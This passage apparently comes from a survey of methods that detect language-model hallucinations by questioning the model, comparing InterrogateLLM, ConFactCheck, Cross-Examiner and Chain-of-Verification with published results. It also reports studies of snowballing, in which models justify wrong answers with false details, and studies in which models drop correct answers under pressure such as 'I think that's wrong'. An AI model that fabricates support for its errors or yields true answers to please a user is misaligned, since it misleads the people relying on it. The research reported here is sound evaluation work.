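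The method starts with a prompt that contains a few example questions, each followed by its answer, and then a new question. The model answers the new question, and the method checks that answer. A program reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, adds the new answer at the end, and has a model write the question that goes with it. The program repeats this K times (five in the experiments).

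An embedding model then converts the original question and each reconstruction into vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The score is the average cosine similarity:

score = (1/K) × [cos(q, r₁) + … + cos(q, r_K)]

Here q is the vector for the original question and r₁ to r_K are the vectors for the reconstructions. An answer that scores below 0.91 counts as a hallucination. (One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the published algorithm is clear.) Yehuda and colleagues chose 0.91 using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from another dataset, so they needed no labelled answers.

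One of their questions asks which actors played in the 1995 film *Jumanji*. An answer with Robin Williams, Kirsten Dunst and Bonnie Hunt should lead back to *Jumanji* every time, while an invented cast might lead to several different films. To keep the model from writing the same question five times, the program raises the temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random, with each attempt, from 0.6 to 0.92. This increased the average AUROC on film questions from 0.803 to 0.813 but made little difference on the other tasks.

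The test had 3,000 questions about film casts, 3,000 about the author and year of a book, and a set about the capitals of 181 countries. GPT-3 got every capital right, which leaves no errors to detect, so the table omits that case. The last three columns give AUROC:

| Answers from | Task | Wrong answers | Same model reconstructs | Three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
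| GPT-3 | Films | 37% | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3 | Books | 38% | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama-2-7B | Films | 87% | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2-7B | Books | 66% | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2-7B | Capitals | 25% | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| Llama-2-13B | Films | 72% | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2-13B | Books | 58% | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | Capitals | 60% | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.934 |

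When a model reconstructed the questions for its own answers, InterrogateLLM beat the resampling detector SelfCheckGPT in six of the eight cases, mostly by small margins. With GPT-3 and both Llama models reconstructing, it won seven, often by more. But that version writes 15 reconstructions instead of five, and it lets GPT-3 check answers from the much less accurate Llama models. For Llama-2-7B's answers about books, GPT-3 alone scored 0.828, slightly more than all three models together. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from GPT-3's own knowledge, the same problem as when ChatGPT examined LLaMA. (SelfCheckGPT also had some help from GPT-3, which judged whether the resampled answers agreed.)

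Yehuda and colleagues highlight a balanced accuracy of 81% for the three-model version on Llama-2-7B's answers about films. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong answers that the method flags and the share of right answers that it passes. Since 87% of the answers were wrong, flagging every answer would produce a high F1, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The 81% is therefore better evidence than a high F1 would be.

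The capital-city results are much weaker evidence, because comparing the question's vector with the answer's, without any reconstruction, gave an AUROC of 0.95–0.97 for both Llama models. The embedding model apparently places "France" close enough to "Paris" for this comparison alone to distinguish most correct answers from incorrect ones.

The film labels are also doubtful. A cast list counts as wrong if less than 80% of all the distinct names in the model's and dataset's lists appear in both. The dataset's answer for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so a correct list of the ten leading actors would score 10/26, or 38%, and count as a hallucination. GPT-3's error rate of only 37% suggests that the marking was more lenient in practice, but some of the answers labelled as hallucinations may be correct but incomplete.

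Yehuda and colleagues describe three ways in which the method fails:

- Many questions can have the same answer. "Antarctica" is a correct answer to the question of where Bailey Peninsula is, but nobody could reconstruct the question from it. An author who published two books in one year causes the same problem on a smaller scale.
- A model can make the same mistake in both directions, first inventing a cast for a film and then linking that cast to the film. Using several models for the reconstruction made this less common.
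- A partly false answer can still lead back to the right question. If a model adds one wrong actor to an otherwise correct cast, the rest of the cast still identifies the film.

LM vs LM could have handled "Antarctica" easily because its examiner starts from a full sentence and can ask about anything connected to it. InterrogateLLM suits questions with answers specific enough to identify the question.

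In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested InterrogateLLM on eight newer open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.70 to 0.75 and averaged 0.715, compared with an average of 0.710 for semantic entropy, a resampling method that groups answers by meaning. Across all seven benchmarks, which also include mathematics, programming and agent tasks, InterrogateLLM's average for each model was between 0.71 and 0.74, about 0.01 or 0.02 above semantic entropy. So with these models, working backwards was at best slightly better than resampling. CHORD itself, a detector trained on the internal activations of other models, reached 0.80–0.83 on TriviaQA for the Llama and Qwen models.

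### One question for every key fact

ConFactCheck needs only the text, not the question that led to it, so it can also check a biography or an article. It works in five steps:

1. A tagging program splits the text into sentences and picks out the key facts, which are mostly names, dates and numbers.
2. A small language model, trained for this task, writes a question for each key fact. It gets the sentence as context and the fact as the intended answer.
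3. The model under test answers each question in a fresh prompt. A different model can also do this.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares each new answer with the original fact and flags any that don't match.
5. For the facts that do match, a statistical test estimates how confident the model was in its new answer. ConFactCheck flags the fact if the confidence was low.

The score for a sentence is the share of its key facts that end up flagged.

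Gupta and colleagues give the example "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." The tagger picks out Argentina, the World Cup and the list of years as key facts. The model's new answers are Argentina, the FIFA World Cup, and 1978, 1986 and 2022. Only the years don't match, so ConFactCheck can report them as the suspicious part of the sentence.

The last step examines the probabilities of the model's five most likely choices for the next token. The more confident the model is, the more of the probability falls on one choice. ConFactCheck uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of values departs from a given distribution, and flags the fact if the probabilities are not significantly different from an even spread. With only five values, the test is only a crude measure. The step also requires token probabilities, which some commercial APIs don't provide.

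#### How well it did

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. These were Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts; WebQA, a set of simple factual questions; and WikiBio, a set of biographies with a label for each sentence. GPT-3 wrote the biographies, so on WikiBio Llama and Qwen were checking another model's text.

The scores are AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the detector flags more and more answers. Unlike with AUROC, the score for random guessing depends on the share of wrong answers. It equals that share, so a score of 0.70 is excellent if 10% of the answers are wrong but no better than chance if 70% are.

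| Dataset and model | ConFactCheck | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WebQA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| WebQA, Qwen | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| WikiBio, Llama | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| WikiBio, Qwen | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The strongest version of SelfCheckGPT, which prompts a model to judge the agreement, did better than ConFactCheck in four of the eight comparisons and tied in one. Both methods average 0.785. The paper's abstract describes ConFactCheck as more accurate than the baselines, but the table better supports the paper's conclusion that it performs on par with them.

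Gupta and colleagues don't report how often Llama and Qwen were wrong, so we can't tell how far these scores are above chance. They do report this for three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3. Each cell gives ConFactCheck's AUC-PR, with the share of wrong answers in brackets:

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.49) |
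| Phi-3, 7 billion | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.46) |
| Phi-3, 13 billion | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.50) |

The scores look similar for all three model sizes, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that detection is consistent across them. On Natural Questions, however, the method scored only 0.04 above guessing with the smallest model, compared with 0.17 with the largest.

Much of ConFactCheck's performance with Llama came from the confidence test. With only the questions and the comparison of answers, it scored 0.66 on Natural Questions, 0.79 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on WebQA. The confidence test raised these scores by 0.07, 0.04 and 0.10. Without the test, ConFactCheck did clearly worse than resampling on two of the three datasets. For Qwen, the test added no more than 0.03.

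Having the other model answer the questions didn't help either. When Qwen answered the questions about Llama's text, AUC-PR was 0.02–0.03 lower than when Llama answered them itself. Having Llama answer the questions about Qwen's text made almost no difference. The two models are similar in size, so this doesn't show whether a much stronger model would help.

Uncertainty in the labels limits what we can conclude from small differences. GPT-4.1-mini labeled the answers as right or wrong, and Gupta and colleagues had two people check 150 labels for each of the three question-answering datasets. On Natural Questions, the two people agreed with each other 96% of the time but with the automatic labels only 83–84% of the time.

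#### What it cost

On Natural Questions, ConFactCheck made an average of 3.8 model calls per answer, one for each key fact and one for the comparison, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. With Llama, ConFactCheck took 9.5 seconds and SelfCheckGPT took 13.4, so ConFactCheck was about 1.4 times as fast with about a fifth of the calls. ConFactCheck also spends time tagging the text and writing the questions, and the 3.8 calls don't include calls to the small model that writes them. INSIDE, which compares the internal representations of ten sampled answers, took only 4.9 seconds but scored lower than ConFactCheck on every dataset.

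ConFactCheck's speed advantage depends on SelfCheckGPT using 20 samples. When Gupta and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT with five samples on WebQA, using Llama, it took 8.4 seconds, slightly less than ConFactCheck's 8.8, and its score stayed at 0.54. ConFactCheck still scored clearly higher on that dataset. They don't report five-sample results for HotpotQA or WikiBio, where SelfCheckGPT had the higher score with Llama.

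#### Does it matter which facts the plan covers?

Gupta and colleagues also replaced the tagged facts with the same number of randomly chosen words. The average AUC-PR over both models and the three question-answering datasets fell only from 0.76 to 0.75, and Llama did slightly better on WebQA with random words. In a short answer, a question about almost any word will probably involve the same central fact. The choice of words may matter more in longer texts, which this comparison didn't include.

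Because the questions come from the sentence, they mostly restate it in different ways. For the claim that Edmund is the second oldest Pevensie child, ConFactCheck might ask who the second oldest is, or where Edmund comes in the order. The LM vs LM examiner asked for the ages of all four children, but ConFactCheck wouldn't, because the ages aren't in the sentence.

Restating a claim from another direction can still be useful. A model that wrongly gives an octahedron eight vertices might repeat the error when asked how many vertices an octahedron has. If asked instead which regular solid has eight vertices, it would probably say the cube. But a tagger that looks for names, dates and numbers would probably pick out "eight" and miss "octahedron", so ConFactCheck might ask only the first question.

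#### A true answer that fails

Gupta and colleagues explain the procedure with a hypothetical example, the true sentence "The FIFA World Cup in 2022 was won by Argentina." One of the questions is "When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup?" The model correctly answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. This doesn't match the original fact, 2022, so ConFactCheck flags the year. The confidence test then flags "Argentina", so ConFactCheck marks two of the true sentence's three facts as hallucinated.

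An examiner that could ask a follow-up question would only need to ask whether Argentina won in 2022. ConFactCheck can't ask one, so a badly worded question can decide the result. Gupta and colleagues mention another weak question, "Who was the building named after?" The model answering it doesn't see the sentence that the question writer had as context, so it can't identify the building.

Some of ConFactCheck's apparent mistakes are problems with the benchmark. In one case, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but the benchmark's label covered only the building's name, so the flag counted as a false alarm.

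### Follow-ups with an expected answer

The experiment by Villa and colleagues, cited earlier as evidence that models often write useless questions, mainly tested Cross-Examiner. A model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice. Cross-Examiner then writes yes/no questions about the explanation, each with the answer a consistent model should give.

It first breaks the question and the explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object. "The Jewish person was donating items" becomes [Jewish person, was, donating items]. It then looks for four patterns, in this order of priority:

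- **Path:** the object of a triple from the question is the subject of a triple from the explanation.
- **Branch:** one of the answer options is the subject of a triple from each.
- **Explanation statement:** a triple from the explanation mentions an answer option.
- **Question statement:** a triple from the question mentions an answer option.

A language model turns the triples into a question. The expected answer depends on the pattern and on whether the triples contain a negation. A final check compares the expected answer with the model's reply.

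In the published example, a Jewish person at a charity dinner was donating items for auction and a Sikh person was handing out flyers about their cause. The question is "Who is giving?" The model explains that the Jewish person was giving items and the Sikh person was giving information, but it then chooses the Sikh person. The path pattern uses [Jewish person, was, donating items] and [donating items, is, giving items] to produce a question about whether donating items implies that the Jewish person was giving items. The expected answer is yes.

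The same example shows how a plan can go wrong. Another planned question is "Is donating items giving?", with the expected answer no. A model that answers yes to both questions is consistent but fails the second one. The expected answers conflict because the model's explanation doesn't fit its conclusion. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that Cross-Examiner can't detect this kind of inconsistency.

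#### The ratings

Villa and colleagues compared Cross-Examiner with a language model that wrote the questions and expected answers without using triples. The table shows the best setup of each kind. The counts follow from the published percentages. A failure means the system produced no question or no expected answer.

| | Cross-Examiner | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions requested | 40 | 60 |
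| Failures | 12 (30.0%) | 4 (6.7%) |
| Full marks | 18 (45.0%) | 23 (38.3%) |
| Lower marks | 10 (25.0%) | 33 (55.0%) |
| Full marks, excluding failures | 64% | 41% |

With so few questions, the gap between 45.0% and 38.3% could easily be due to chance. The Wilson interval is 31–60% for Cross-Examiner and 27–51% for the language model alone. Cross-Examiner also had more chances to score well, because its result is the best of 18 set-ups, while the result for the language model alone is the best of nine.

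The advantage is clearer if we leave out failures. Villa and colleagues argue that failures do less harm than poor questions, since a program can easily discard an empty result but can't easily recognise a poor question. But the language model alone produced more good questions in total from the same 20 explanations. Which method is better depends on how much harm the 33 poor questions would do.

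Cross-Examiner also did better on average across all set-ups, with about 31% of its questions getting full marks compared with 20% for language models alone. The largest difference was in the expected answers. Among questions that could have revealed a contradiction, the expected answer was wrong for about 30% of those written by a language model alone, 9% of those based on triples extracted by a conventional parser, and none of those based on triples extracted by a language model.

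Set-ups that requested one question produced an average of 0.38 good questions per explanation. Requesting two raised the average to 0.65, but requesting a third didn't raise it further, and the failure rate rose from 32% to 52%. The explanations were at most four sentences long, so the system may have run out of patterns.

All 20 explanations came from one older model, Flan-UL2, and from one dataset, a test of social bias. Villa and colleagues also rated only the questions. They don't report how many contradictions the questions exposed or whether those contradictions indicated wrong answers, so Cross-Examiner has no scores to compare with those of LM vs LM.

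#### Consistent and false

An example in the instructions for the human raters shows why consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A man is scared of the dark, a woman likes to swim, and the question is which of them is a fish. The model answers that the woman likes to swim and is therefore a fish. Cross-Examiner can ask whether liking to swim implies that she is a fish, but a consistent model will answer yes, so the absurd answer passes the test.

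An examiner in LM vs LM might reject the claim based on background knowledge that people aren't fish, or generate a question about whether the woman has gills. Cross-Examiner takes its expected answer only from the explanation, so the model passes by repeating its mistake. This is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation is consistent, which was Villa and colleagues' aim, but it can't replace a test of factual accuracy.

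### What a plan gains and loses

The number of calls for LM vs LM is for a single run with the questions in batches.

| | LM vs LM | InterrogateLLM | ConFactCheck | Cross-Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | a claim | an answer to a known question | any factual text | an explanation |
| Source of the questions | the examiner's own ideas | the answer and reversed examples | tagged names, dates and numbers | patterns in triples |
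| Can follow up an answer | yes | no | no | no |
| Compares replies with | nothing fixed | the original question | the original fact | an expected yes or no |
| Model calls | 8–10 | 5, or 15 with three models | 3.8 | not reported |

Planning the questions covers the details of a claim more reliably. In the claim about Ben Findon, ConFactCheck would probably have tagged "Irish" and written a question about his nationality, which the LM vs LM examiner never asked about. But such a plan covers only what the text mentions, while an examiner that improvises can ask about Augustus's portraits to test a claim about his beard.

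Planned questions also make the number of model calls easier to predict. In ConFactCheck it depends on how many key facts the text contains, while in LM vs LM it depends on when the examiner stops asking.

Finally, an expected answer simplifies the verdict and should leave fewer unclear cases than in LM vs LM, because when the expected answer is "yes", a program only has to check for that. It also lets people inspect the questions before anyone uses them, as Villa and colleagues did. The expected answer still has to be right, and in the World Cup example it was too narrow.

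Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, use planned yes/no questions to compare a source document with its translation or summary. Questions based on each text are answered from the other. The framework compares texts rather than questioning a model, so it can find omissions and contradictions but can't show whether the source is true.

The main disadvantage of planning questions in advance is that a system can't follow up on a suspicious answer. Follow-up questions improved LM vs LM's scores only slightly, so losing them may not matter much. But they did help GPT-3 avoid rejecting true claims, and ConFactCheck rejects a true claim in the World Cup example.

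A plan doesn't have to be limited to one round. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation after a model's answer for up to 20 turns, taking the follow-ups from a library of prompts. At each turn, a trained detector uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely the reply is to be a hallucination. The method then finds the sharpest swing in these scores, which is the largest value of

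|s(k+1) − 2s(k) + s(k−1)|

where s(k) is the score at turn k. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 in three successive turns give 1.3, while a constant score gives 0. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average swing was more than twice as large in conversations that began with a hallucination as in those that began with a correct answer. Each reply stays in the conversation, as in LM vs LM, but the method still can't ask about a particular contradiction, and it needs labelled data and access to the model's internals.

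A plan can also vary with the claim. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, argue that fixed procedures are brittle because they treat simple facts and complicated causal claims the same way. In their system, one model drafts a plan for the claim and another estimates how well the plan will work. If the estimate is too low, the system revises the plan before using it. The plans are for using search engines, calculators and other tools, not for questioning a model, but a similar review might catch a flawed question like "When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup?" before it is asked.

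A system could also combine the two approaches by starting with ConFactCheck's questions and having an examiner follow up only on the answers that don't match. Each follow-up would take about three more calls, for the question, the answer and a new verdict. An average text with one mismatch would need about seven calls, still fewer than a single run of LM vs LM.

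## Whether the examinee should see its earlier claim

ConFactCheck puts each question to the model in a fresh prompt, whereas the LM vs LM prompt restates the claim and attributes it to the examinee. An examinee that sees its claim may give answers that fit it, and then the contradiction that would have exposed the error never appears. In a fresh prompt, the examinee can't fit its answers to the claim, but a follow-up such as "Was that her first degree?" makes no sense because the answer it refers to is missing too.

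Cohen and colleagues don't report a test of LM vs LM with the claim hidden, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

### How earlier text shapes an answer

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including text it wrote itself. In the documents it was trained on, later sentences mostly agree with earlier ones. An article that gives a chemist's year of birth as 1960 rarely gives 1971 as the year of her doctorate. A model that has written "1960" is therefore more likely to put the doctorate in the 1980s, even if it would have answered "1971" without the earlier sentence.

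An examinee that adjusts connected facts to fit its earlier claim is harder to catch than one that only repeats the claim, because questions about those facts can no longer expose the error.

### The snowballing experiment

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often back up a wrong answer with a false detail that they reject when asked about it separately. The researchers call this snowballing, because one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. They suspect it happens because models are trained to continue correct text but, in use, have to continue their own mistakes.

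They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- **Primes:** whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The correct answer is always yes.
- **Senators:** whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The correct answer is always no.
- **Flights:** whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights. The correct answer is always no.

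A wrong answer to any of these needs a specific false detail to support it, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. ChatGPT extracted the factors and names from the wrong replies, and the researchers picked out the false flights by hand. In a new session, they then asked the model that gave the wrong answer about the detail alone, for example whether 10733 is divisible by 3.

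| | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false detail recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false detail recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 37% | 374 | 93% |
| Senators | 153 | 69% | 435 | 74% |
| Flights | 410 | 97% | 442 | 94% |
| Average of the three sets | | 67% | | 87% |

(The paper's count for ChatGPT and senators, 98 out of 153, is 64% and not the printed 69%. This hardly changes the average.)

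In one case, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The multiplication is wrong, since

13 × 745 = 9685

and dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5. When the question was only whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

GPT-4 made this mistake because it answered before doing any working, beginning 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No". After "No", the natural continuation is a factorisation, and every factorisation of a prime number is false. An examiner that asked in a fresh session whether 13 was a factor would have found the contradiction immediately.

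Zhang, Press and colleagues designed these questions to provoke snowballing. A model can't test a four-digit number for primality in the single step before its first word, so it often guesses and then justifies the guess. The 67% and 87% therefore don't measure how often a model could recognise an ordinary factual error. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Newer reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they should make this kind of error less often. Snowballing still occurred with the new prompt, however. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes, and 55 of them contained a false detail that it could recognise as false when asked separately.

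The experiment also lacks a comparison that matters for cross-examination, because nobody asked GPT-4 about the factor 13 in the original session, where its wrong answer was still in view. It might have corrected itself there too.

### Checking a draft with and without the draft in view

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison with Llama 65B, a Meta model. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes a draft, writes questions that check the facts in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. The versions differ in what the model has in view when it answers:

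- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and answers in one go, below the draft.
- **Two-step:** a new prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers.

In the paper's example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. Separate questions about their birthplaces get the correct answers, Chicago and Boston.

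The first two result columns give the percentage of listed names that were correct. The third gives F1 for questions with several answers, and the fourth gives the percentage of facts in biographies that an automatic fact-checker found to be supported.

| | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Several answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
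| Joint | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but the gains were modest and the list tests were small. Judging from the averages over 56 Wikidata questions, the joint version left about 23 correct names and 55 false ones, while the two-step version left about 21 correct and 38 false. The two-step version did better on one of the two list tasks and the factored version on the other, so it's unclear whether the answers also need to be hidden from one another.

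Comparing the answers with the draft helped more than hiding the draft. On biographies, hiding it added 2.9 points, and an extra prompt that checked each answer against the draft for inconsistencies added another 7.7. In LM vs LM, the examiner makes this comparison, and the examiner of the octahedron claim failed at it.

The form of the question also matters. With the draft hidden, open questions led to 22% correct names on the Wikipedia lists, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. With the draft in view, both kinds led to 15%. A yes/no question like "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" puts the claim back into the prompt, which partly defeats the purpose of a fresh session. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

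They also found that Llama answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly, although only about 17% of the names in its lists belonged there. This fits the idea that a model can often give correct answers about facts it got wrong in its draft. But recalling where a given politician was born is probably easier than naming politicians born in a given city, so separating the questions may not explain the whole gap.

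### Sticking to a visible answer

A more recent experiment changes only whether a model can see its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. It had to choose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second prompt showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and then asked for a final answer. Some prompts also included advice from another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. (There was no other model. The researchers made up the advice.)

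The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first:

| | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Prompts with opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All prompts, first answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When Gemma could see its own answer and received no advice, it never changed the answer. When the answer was hidden, it sometimes gave a different one, because the researchers sampled its words partly at random. Resampling relies on this variation, and showing the answer removed it.

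In a separate test, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma easy questions about which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and kept it in the other quarter of cases, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. This suggests that a model can correct a visible mistake when the truth is obvious, but not reliably.

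The last row of the table suggests an easy change to LM vs LM. Gemma stuck to the visible answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. An examiner could keep the claim in the prompt but attribute it to someone else, which would preserve the continuity of the conversation. Nobody seems to have tried this in a cross-examination, and it may not work as well for open questions as for a choice between two latitudes.

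Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 56%

When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would be a drop from 75% to about 27%. So an examinee may keep a false claim when the questions are neutral and abandon a true one as soon as the examiner objects.

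### Dropping a correct answer

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressured nine reasoning models after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Each conversation continued for eight rounds, with messages in random order that included "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise and the suggestion of a particular wrong answer. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

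| Model | Correct answers dropped at least once |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 52% |

Every model except Claude 4.5 was significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, on a score that penalises early changes most. Many of the changes were temporary, and Claude returned to the correct answer in about half of its cases. Suggesting a wrong answer was the most or second most effective message against every model. "Are you sure?" had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B and a moderate effect on DeepSeek-R1.

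Most examiners will be gentler than this, so the percentages probably overstate the risk in a normal examination. But they show that the significance of a changed answer depends on the examinee. Claude 4.5 changed about half of its correct answers, while a change from GPT-5.1 would be rare and deserve attention.

Li and colleagues started only from correct answers, so we can't tell whether the models would have dropped wrong ones more readily. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested both, using smaller open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then sent a second message in the same session:

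| Second message | Correct answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became correct (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |

A bare objection made Qwen abandon 60% of its correct answers and correct only 15% of its wrong ones. An examiner that counted every abandoned answer as a contradiction would therefore reject most of the true claims.

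Asking again had little effect in either direction, so repeating a question within a session is a weak test. When a message contained an answer, Qwen often adopted it, whether it was right or wrong. An examiner should avoid questions such as "Wasn't it Zagreb?", since the reply may only repeat the suggested answer.

The wording of the follow-up mattered for another small model too. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), nine rounds of "Are you sure?" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.6% to 26.8% at its lowest point. With "You are wrong", accuracy fell from 31.5% to 19.1%.

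Tran also tried fresh sessions. Qwen had kept all 81 of its wrong answers when asked to answer again, and asking the original question in a new chat corrected none of them. This is weak evidence against using fresh sessions for cross-examination, because Qwen always chose the most likely next word, so the same question would almost inevitably bring the same answer. Cross-examination asks different questions, and it only needs the examinee to contradict the wrong answer, not to find the right one. Still, the result shows that removing the earlier conversation isn't enough without also changing the question.

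### Errors over several turns

As an examination continues in one session, the examinee has more of its own text to build on. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changed over three turns with models from late 2025. A second model read the conversation and wrote each follow-up question, and the model under test had to cite a source for every factual statement. A judge with web search then checked whether the source existed and supported the statement.

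Error rates rose from turn to turn in questions about law, research and medicine, and fell in coding. Averaged over all turns and subjects, 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's statements contained errors without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 54% and 38%. These averages count each coding response as a single statement.

Fan and colleagues argue that the models build on their earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first reply to a research question appeared again later:

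| Model | Wrong references in first reply | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (4%) |

Models do carry errors forward, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) lists repeated false claims as one type of "context pollution". But at least 80% of the wrong references never reappeared, so direct repetition probably explains only part of the rise.

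The questions also changed between turns. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement in coding to narrower requests, which went from building a program to fixing one function. In law or medicine, a narrower question may be harder because it concerns a more obscure detail. Separating this effect from that of earlier mistakes would require asking the models the same follow-up questions in fresh sessions.

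Conversations about images provide some support for the self-contamination explanation. In *MM-Snowball*, by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), accuracy drops sharply after a misleading premise in the third turn. It recovers in the sixth, when the question includes an instruction to look closely at the image again. The image was available throughout, but the models gave more weight to the conversation. A model that answers from memory has no image to re-examine, and a fresh session may be the closest substitute for looking again.

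### Weighing the two designs

Fresh sessions reveal more contradictions, but this doesn't show that they are better, because hiding the claim could also produce more contradictions when the claim is true. An examinee that can see its true claim can try to keep its other answers consistent with it, which may prevent careless mistakes. We can't tell from the figures from Kumaran and colleagues whether this happens, because they combine correct and incorrect first answers.

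An example with invented rates shows what is at stake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are false, and the examiner rejects every claim that runs into a contradiction:

| | Shared session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| False claims contradicted | 90 (30%) | 210 (70%) |
| True claims contradicted | 35 (5%) | 105 (15%) |
| Precision | 72% | 67% |
| Recall | 30% | 70% |

Here separate sessions catch more than twice as many errors, but each contradiction is slightly weaker evidence of an error. As before, the better choice depends on whether the program deletes rejected claims or someone looks them up.

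Separate sessions also take more calls (12–14 instead of 8–10, by the earlier estimates), though the prompts are shorter without the record. The examiner can still keep the full record and base its follow-ups on it, as long as each question makes sense by itself. For example, it would need to ask "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo leave in 2003?" rather than "Which club did he leave?"

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) first reported an advantage when Claude reviewed its own text in a new session, but Song later found no clear benefit. That result doesn't count against using separate sessions for cross-examination, because a reviewer still sees the whole text, including its mistakes.

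A mixed design seems sensible. The examiner could ask its opening questions in separate sessions, without mentioning the claim, and open a shared session only if the answers conflict. In that session, it could present both statements without saying where they came from and ask which is right. The examiner would already have recorded the independent answers, so the examinee couldn't adjust them to fit.

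### An illustration: one claim examined both ways

In this invented example, an examinee claims that the chemist Ingrid Falk was born in 1960, but she was born in 1946. The examinee has learned a good deal about her career, but it guessed her birth year.

| Question | Shared session, claim in view | Separate sessions, claim hidden |
|---|---|---|
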